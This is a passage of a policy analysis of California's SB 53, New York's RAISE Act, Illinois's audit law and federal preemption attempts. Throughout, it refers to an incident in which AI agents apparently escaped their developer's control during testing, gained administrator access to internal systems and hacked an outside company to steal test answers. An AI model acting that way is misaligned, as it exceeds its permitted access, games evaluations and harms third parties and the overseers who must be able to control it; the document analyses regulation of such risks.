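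The first prominent complaint came within six weeks, in February, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigations. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Her remark shows that a senior legislator responsible for AI policy could not tell whether companies were complying, but it doesn't show that they were breaking the law.

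Employees could help answer that question, but the whistleblower section protects few of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. In a case like the July incident, a researcher whose job is to assess catastrophic risks would probably qualify for protection. An engineer who maintained the test network and noticed agents using it strangely might not, and a contractor doing the same work would not.

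By early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The state also accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigations by withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

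The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and failed to follow its internal policies. If those policies include its published safety framework, the same conduct could also violate SB 53. The allegations have not been tested in court. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

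Bonta is using the older laws to seek damages and a court order stopping OpenAI's risky conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. Such general laws also let states without a frontier AI law get involved. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the incident.

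Bonta does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 itself. The maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone gives a company of that size almost no financial reason to report an embarrassing incident, although several violations could add up, and a public finding that the company had lied about safety would hurt it in other ways.

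### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, it became the first major AI lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require monitoring for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

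The July hack made the old position hard to defend because it showed that OpenAI's own models could harm outsiders before release, while most of SB 53's transparency duties begin only at release. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breakouts of their own, so OpenAI could present the problem as industry-wide.

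OpenAI also had a strategic reason, which it calls "reverse federalism". States would adopt compatible core protections while Congress remained deadlocked, and those protections would eventually become the national standard. OpenAI had backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois on this basis. A company that helps write state rules has a better chance of getting a national rule it can accept. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said that reverse federalism "seems kinda like normal federalism". He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers and it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

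Competition probably mattered too. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that training was still on hold. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down voluntarily. A legal duty would impose at least some of the same burdens on rivals. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking, then take credit for slowing them down.

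The request was narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers the Hugging Face hack but not an escape that stays inside the developer's own network, even though Bonta's complaint describes agents gaining administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. A model that takes control of its developer's infrastructure could be more dangerous than one that steals test answers from another company.

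OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. Three months later, the state was still recommending wider incident reporting.

### SB 53 as a way to gather evidence

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) took a more sympathetic view of the law in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November. They argued that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, through the "trust but verify" approach of the 2025 California report.

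On this view, SB 53 is meant to help the state work out what to require next, so it's a mistake to criticize it for failing to ban dangerous releases. The Carnegie team called the law a "critical first step" and wanted California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. They also identified basic choices that would shape how the law works, including which companies it should cover and how detailed safety frameworks should be.

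Several people involved in the report have ties to the state or the companies. Scott Singer, its lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 report. The report discloses that Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, that another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and that a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Some of its authors were in effect assessing their own idea, though these ties don't refute the report's argument.

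It is fair to judge a transparency law by the evidence it produces, and SB 53 did poorly by that measure in the most important case of its first year, the July hack. The public learned about the hack from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI, which chose to disclose its role. METR and Redwood learned more because OpenAI let them in, with restrictions. Mission Local reported that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The figure in Bonta's complaint of more than 80 losses of control during testing came from OpenAI, which gave it to his office. None of this information came from SB 53's incident reports.

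The law may be producing better evidence in private, because the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send the state could describe problems that never became reportable incidents. But the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments behind these summaries, so a company that assesses less may have less to disclose. Arnold and Llerena warned that tying a reporting duty to an assessment can discourage companies from making a rigorous one.

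The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. Legislators deciding how to amend SB 53 may therefore never see some of the most relevant evidence it produces. The first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will not make up for this if few incidents qualify.

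### Proposals for a stronger regime

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the law for lacking minimum safety measures and being hard to keep current, while noting that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Two proposals from outside the legislature would address both problems by giving officials power to set and revise requirements.

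A proposed ballot initiative would have bypassed the legislature and the governor's veto. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), a fiscal review dated 20 January, describes a seven-member California AI Safety Commission with authority over companies that do substantial AI research in the state. The commission would have decided how capable an AI system must be to come under the rules. This would have avoided SB 53's reliance on computing power only if the commission could find a dependable way to measure capability.

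The commission could have refused companies annual certification, delayed increases in their AI systems' capabilities in limited circumstances, and issued emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. It could have fined a company up to 20% of its California revenue for certain violations. Executives would have faced personal fines of up to $1 million for some knowing violations and two to six years in prison for certain willful ones. The analyst expected the regulatory system to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly by the companies.

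The initiative did not create a commission. California's November 2026 recommendations present emergency shutdown authority as new, and the state still needs legislation to obtain it. The analyst's review is a routine step for proposed initiatives and is not evidence of public support. If voters had adopted the measure, its rules, including any mistakes, would have been hard to change or repeal, because California's legislature generally needs voters' approval to amend a law they passed, unless the law itself allows amendments.

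The other proposal came from Newsom himself. In September he ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and on 18 November he released the results. The state's Government Operations Agency had written them after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations:

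- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

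The recommended duties and powers need further legislation to become law. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws on independent AI assessment. He leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on a bill, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

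The recommendations go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill did not let state officials order a shutdown on their own authority, and it covered only the largest models, while the proposed baseline standards would apply to every AI company. One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it imposed strict standards on basic functions, and legislators will have to avoid doing the same.

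An emergency shutdown power is useful only if someone knows that a model needs to be shut down. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The power would therefore do little good unless continuous outside testing and wider incident reporting were already working.

The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement needs a more precise definition. If it applies only when AI designs a successor "without human input", a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step, even if AI did nearly all the work. A cap that covered every use of AI in research would include ordinary coding assistance. A workable rule would probably have to depend on how much of the research AI does and how much control people really have over it. The state would need access to companies' internal work to check either, and SB 53 doesn't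 provide that access.

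## New York, Illinois and the spread of outside audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. RAISE was then much stricter than the law California eventually enacted, but New York rewrote RAISE before it took effect, and it now closely resembles SB 53. Illinois borrowed much of SB 53's wording in 2026 and added a mandatory yearly audit by an outside body, a requirement both other states had dropped.

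### How the RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores argued that AI companies undercut one another on safety to release models faster, and that a legal minimum would protect the careful companies. He wrote that New York had already solved this problem in cybersecurity. Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's safeguards to seatbelts and airbags.

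New York's bill lost its audit and whistleblower provisions before the final vote. As Gounardes introduced it in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, and it let the attorney general demand the unredacted report. The bill also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who warned of a serious risk, even if the company had broken no law. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York initially passed an audit requirement and later removed it, but the text that the legislature passed in June had no audit clause.

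The June text, the New York State Senate version, was still strict. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Deploying" included most uses of a model inside the company, so the ban applied even without a public release. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Incidents included theft of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, or autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under this definition, it would have been harder for OpenAI to argue that it didn't need to report the attack on Hugging Face than under SB 53's.

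Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to change it. In her approval memo, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repealed everything the first bill had added and replaced it with new text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that much of the replacement came from California, though some of New York's provisions survived.

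| | RAISE as introduced, March 2025 | RAISE as passed in June and signed in December 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
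| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No separate rule |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of training compute cost, 15% for repeats | $10 million, or $30 million for repeats | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats |

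The ban on deployment was the most important provision the amendment removed. CSIS uses Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to illustrate what the ban could have done. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to a limited set of vetted organizations. No authority could have required this, and another company might have released the model publicly.

Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly justified, because "unreasonable risk" is as hard to measure in New York as it was in SB 1047. But even a vague standard can cover an obviously reckless release. The June text also let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation, while the amended act allows only penalties.

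New York improved on California in some respects. According to the New York State Senate text, the amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for its costs. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as what happened after an incident. It may also pass companies' summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies, which SB 53 doesn't clearly allow. The office could use its rulemaking power to restore some of the lost disclosure without another vote in the legislature.

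### Illinois keeps the audit

Illinois lawmakers filed the first of SB 315's four amendments on 11 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Its co-sponsors included the Republican leaders of both chambers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

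OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, but the trade group Chamber of Progress called its audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and the safety group Secure AI. They clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They also ruled out private lawsuits and delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

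Even Daniel Didech, the bill's lead House sponsor, thought a federal approach would be best. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* quotes him telling NBC News, "The states shouldn't be doing this." The Illinois bill was a substitute for action that Congress had not taken.

Only part of the act is delayed until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that whistleblower protections and the duty to file a disclosure statement with the state begin on 1 January 2027. The safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The act sets no later date for incident reports or the transparency reports that accompany new models, so these should also start in 2027.

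| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, for employees who handle safety incident risks | No | Yes, for employees who handle safety incident risks |
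| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats |
| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

All three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also share the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test, and nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

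Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws are a patchwork. Levi and colleagues say they are, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have created a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate for these three laws, because a company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere and publish one framework for all three states. The only major extra cost is the Illinois audit.

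### Whether SB 53 locked in a template

CSIS compared nine frameworks, six of which were state bills, including the vetoed SB 1047. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures appeared in all nine: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. The frameworks differed much more on which models, companies and harms to cover.

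CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a less controversial text, New York and Massachusetts moved towards it. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses California's coverage test and would require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require audits, but it is far from final approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a Republican, Sarah Lightner, introduced the Michigan bill, so interest in these rules is not limited to Democrats.

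New York's amendment is good evidence for the lock-in effect, because it repeats SB 53's definitions almost word for word. But other causes are hard to rule out, because companies lobbied in every state and many of the same people advised several governments. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the EU's code and the California report.

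Illinois is the best test of the idea, and the lock-in there was only partial. Its legislators went beyond SB 53 on audits but copied that law's definition of an incident, under which losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Pritzker signed the act ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. All three states' laws therefore have the gap that the attack exposed in California's.

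In October 2026 AEI assessed the three laws and called mandated transparency "the right starting point", because AI is developing too quickly for detailed technical rules to keep up. AEI's support is notable because it is a free-market think tank, and many free-market groups want Congress to override such laws. ARI responds by quoting the California report: "Transparency alone is insufficient". The Illinois audit may appeal to both sides because it adds verification without prescribing any safety technique.

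### What an Illinois auditor can check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit of whether a large developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. For example, a company's framework might promise to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay release if the model scores above a set level. An auditor can ask for the test records to see whether the model crossed that level, and find out who approved the release. The same section forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor can also compare the company's public claims with its internal documents.

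The auditor has no power to reject the framework for being too weak. The law firm Akerman likens the act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. This arrangement gives companies an incentive to be vague, because precise promises give the auditor more to find fault with, while a company that promises only to "consider appropriate mitigations" will almost always pass. Publishing the frameworks limits the problem a little, because outsiders can see which ones are vague.

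The audit also leaves out some of the act's most important duties. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in sections the audit doesn't cover, so an auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident it should have. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so a diligent auditor can still examine how it handles them.

The act gives auditors fairly strong access. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An Illinois auditor has a legal right to these materials, whereas METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's terms to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

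In the final report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The state is also entitled only to a redacted report, whereas the first version of RAISE provided for unredacted access. An attorney general who suspects that the redactions hide a violation may have to use other investigative powers.

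Critics doubt that anyone knows how to do these audits well. The Center for American Entrepreneurship argued that without a trusted evaluation framework, the results would be inconsistent and even meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly said that the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depended on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The Illinois act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards or practices exist for frontier AI safety.

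This objection applies much more strongly to judging a model's safety than to checking whether a company kept its promises. An auditor can find out that a company skipped a test without a settled science of AI risk. But the quality of the test matters too, and an Illinois audit may offer little beyond the company's own opinion of it. The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to develop methods, though the act does not assign anyone to write them.

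### Who can be an auditor

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But a company can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year, because the act requires neither state approval of auditors nor a minimum term.

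States can reduce this risk by approving the private organizations that assess AI developers or their systems, an approach known as the independent-verification model. California has two new laws in this area. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that could certify AI models, whose developers would then get some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

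Virginia and Connecticut have also enacted versions of the independent-verification model, according to CSIS, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress borrows it.

State approval has an advantage over the Illinois system because officials can remove a verifier that does poor work. But if developers can still choose among approved verifiers, the conflict of interest remains, since each verifier has a reason to be the easiest to satisfy. Legal protection for certified models could draw companies into a voluntary system, but if the verifier's standards were weak, people harmed by a certified model could lose part of their claim. For frontier models, the safest design would probably combine Illinois's audit requirement with state approval of the auditor.

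### Whether duties on evaluators deter independent researchers

CSIS warns that Illinois and Michigan place obligations on third-party evaluators, who are often independent researchers and could face penalties. It thinks this may discourage people from entering a young field and make it harder for a competitive market to form. The concern is serious because few people can evaluate frontier models well. If the legal risk is too high, the work may go to large accounting and consulting firms that can afford insurance but know less about AI.

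Much of this objection does not apply to the Illinois text. Its penalty clause names large frontier developers and does not mention auditors. The duties apply only to a third party that a developer hires for the annual audit, so a university team that tests a public model and publishes the results has no new obligations. The objection fits SB 1047 better, which would have fined auditors who broke its rules.

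Auditors still face some deterrents. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, which could matter in a contract dispute or a fraud case. The ban on financial interests may also exclude researchers who own shares in a developer, and many of the best-qualified people in this small field have worked for one. Illinois could reduce auditors' risk by protecting those who act in good faith, as the act already protects developers' reasonable good-faith statements. The state should keep the conflict rules, because an audit by someone with a stake in the company would be worth much less.

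### How well the compute threshold works

Audit and framework requirements apply only to the models and companies that a law covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how hard it is to write a definition that covers dangerous models without burdening fairly benign ones.

By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × training tokens), a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs about

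6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just enough for the state laws to cover it. A model with 200 billion parameters and the same training data needs about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

The EU's strictest tier for general-purpose models covers the smaller model, but the state laws do not. Developers just above their cutoff can also avoid it easily. If the developer of the larger model used 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25, and the model would probably be almost as capable.

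Model design makes the measure even less reliable. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion of them per token, training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^24 operations. That is below both the state and EU thresholds, although the model might compete with much more expensive ones.

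As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed around 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only those two developers. That count is probably too low, because the compute figures are outside estimates and developers often do not publish the data needed to make them. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic among the companies that the Illinois act covers. The uncertainty is a weakness, since outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the threshold.

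#### Post-training and distillation

Developers increasingly improve models after the initial training run, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. New York and Illinois count this computing too, which closes a potentially large loophole. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws apply.

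The count is still open to dispute. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of attempted answers, and the laws do not specify whether all the computing used to produce them counts. They also do not count computing used after training, although giving a model more time to work on a problem can make it much more capable.

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can give it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing. The June version of RAISE covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. CSIS links this clause to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million. It thinks New York dropped the clause because naming one technique would miss others that produce small but powerful models.

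The clause would have done less to regulate DeepSeek than it seemed to, because it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that had spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have been exempt. The clause would mainly have affected small models from large American companies. Michigan's bill has a similar limit. It covers a model that costs more than $5 million only if its developer spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months.

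#### The revenue test and powers to update the threshold

The $500 million revenue test protects small companies as computing becomes cheaper and more of them can reach 10^26 operations. But a company that has raised billions from investors and has little revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models and still avoid the framework and audit requirements. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passes $500 million in February 2028 would not become a large developer until January 2029, and Illinois would then give it another 90 days before the audit duty applied. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California against company-size tests, but all three states now have one.

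A better rule would keep the compute threshold as a first filter and let an official add a dangerous model that falls below it. The EU's AI Office already has this power. CSIS recommends that American lawmakers consider a similar power. It notes that the threshold could also become too low if models above 10^26 operations prove safe and the frontier moves to 10^27. Developers would need clear criteria and a right to appeal, or they couldn't predict which rules would apply to them.

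None of the three states has given an official that power. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The Illinois agency can only recommend changes in its annual report, and the first report is not due until January 2029.

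## Attempts in Congress and the White House to override state laws

Opponents of state AI rules have good reason to prefer federal action, because a single act of Congress could override state laws, while defeating a bill in California does nothing to stop the next one in Illinois. Since May 2025, lawmakers, the White House and Anthropic have all drafted plans for federal preemption, but Congress has enacted none of them. As of 4 December 2026, the three main frontier AI bills before Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place.

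### The arguments for a single national rule

The most common argument for overriding state laws is that 50 sets of rules would slow companies down. The Next Web (2026) found that industry groups spending on the midterm elections made preventing this their central demand and warned that delay would help China. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort in the House, describes a uniform standard as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations".

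The three state laws on frontier safety are so similar that they barely form a patchwork. The patchwork argument would be stronger if California adopted the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's review recommended, because developers would then face a much tougher regime there than elsewhere. The effect on competition with China depends on what a rule requires. Publishing a safety framework is unlikely to delay a company that spends billions on computing, but a ban on releasing a model could.

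Opponents also argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the office of Rep. Gabe Evans complains that New York's RAISE Act makes the state a "de facto national regulator" because the law covers models developed or used only partly in New York. The letter also lists annual audits among the law's burdens, although New York's legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

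Two Supreme Court cases about pork show the limits of the commerce argument. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because a federal law expressly barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), no federal law barred the state's rule, and the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Congress can override state AI laws, but until it does, a state law is not invalid merely because it affects companies in other states.

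National security is the best argument for federal action. In the LawAI commentary *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to manage a severe AI threat. He wants Congress to start now because a competent regulator takes years to build. He also doubts that Illinois has the capacity to police the auditors developers hire.

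This is a strong case for a federal law, but it doesn't follow that states must stop regulating. Federal and state officials can enforce overlapping rules, as they do for air pollution. Bullock himself would let Congress replace state transparency and audit duties with equivalent federal ones, but he opposes a broad override.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

The federal plans became narrower over time, and most of the later ones offered more regulation in return.

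| Plan | State rules affected | Federal rules offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws on AI models, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers onerous, through lawsuits and funding pressure | None directly | Signed, but cannot override state law by itself |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Laws on AI development | Limited, with no new AI regulator | Congress has not enacted them |
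| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties | Similar duties plus emergency orders | Trahan later revised it |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and power to block models | Not enacted |
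| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state laws | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act | Anthropic promised to revise the override |

The House passed the moratorium by 215 votes to 214 in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate but must deal with fiscal matters. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it, saying it would not protect children and artists.

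The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Still, the governors' objections showed that many Republicans did not want the federal government to take this power from their states. Late that year, Republican leaders in Congress tried to add an override to the annual defense bill and failed again.

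President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to pressure the states. The attorney general was to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The funding threat had a legal weakness, because agencies can impose only conditions that Congress has authorized, and the Senate had just refused to tie broadband money to state AI laws.

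The White House lacked the authority to override state AI laws itself, so in March 2026 it asked Congress to do so. Its recommendations would have barred states from regulating AI development or punishing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would have kept general powers over matters such as fraud and child protection. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, so the plan offered people worried about frontier models very little in return for the loss of state rules.

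Overriding state laws without setting federal safety rules became much harder to defend after Anthropic announced Mythos and its unusual hacking abilities in April. According to Bullock, the administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months, but senior officials now considered mandatory licensing.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to join him. The draft came just after the Illinois legislature passed its audit bill, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the timing was probably not a coincidence.

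The Great American AI Act would have covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), they would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire a private verifier licensed by CAISI, the federal AI testing center. Every six months the verifier would have checked whether the company complied and whether its framework was adequate, which an Illinois auditor has no power to judge. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day.

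The draft would also have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the quality of safety frameworks. Bullock gives xAI as an example of why such standards matter, since the company complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms.

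Bullock found two major gaps. The draft set no clear penalty for a company that ignored a verifier's finding that its protections were inadequate. It also protected whistleblowers only when they reported a violation of federal law, so an employee who warned about something dangerous but legal would have had no protection.

In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt California's training data law and part of its watermark law. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal rules, but state legislatures could not have strengthened them.

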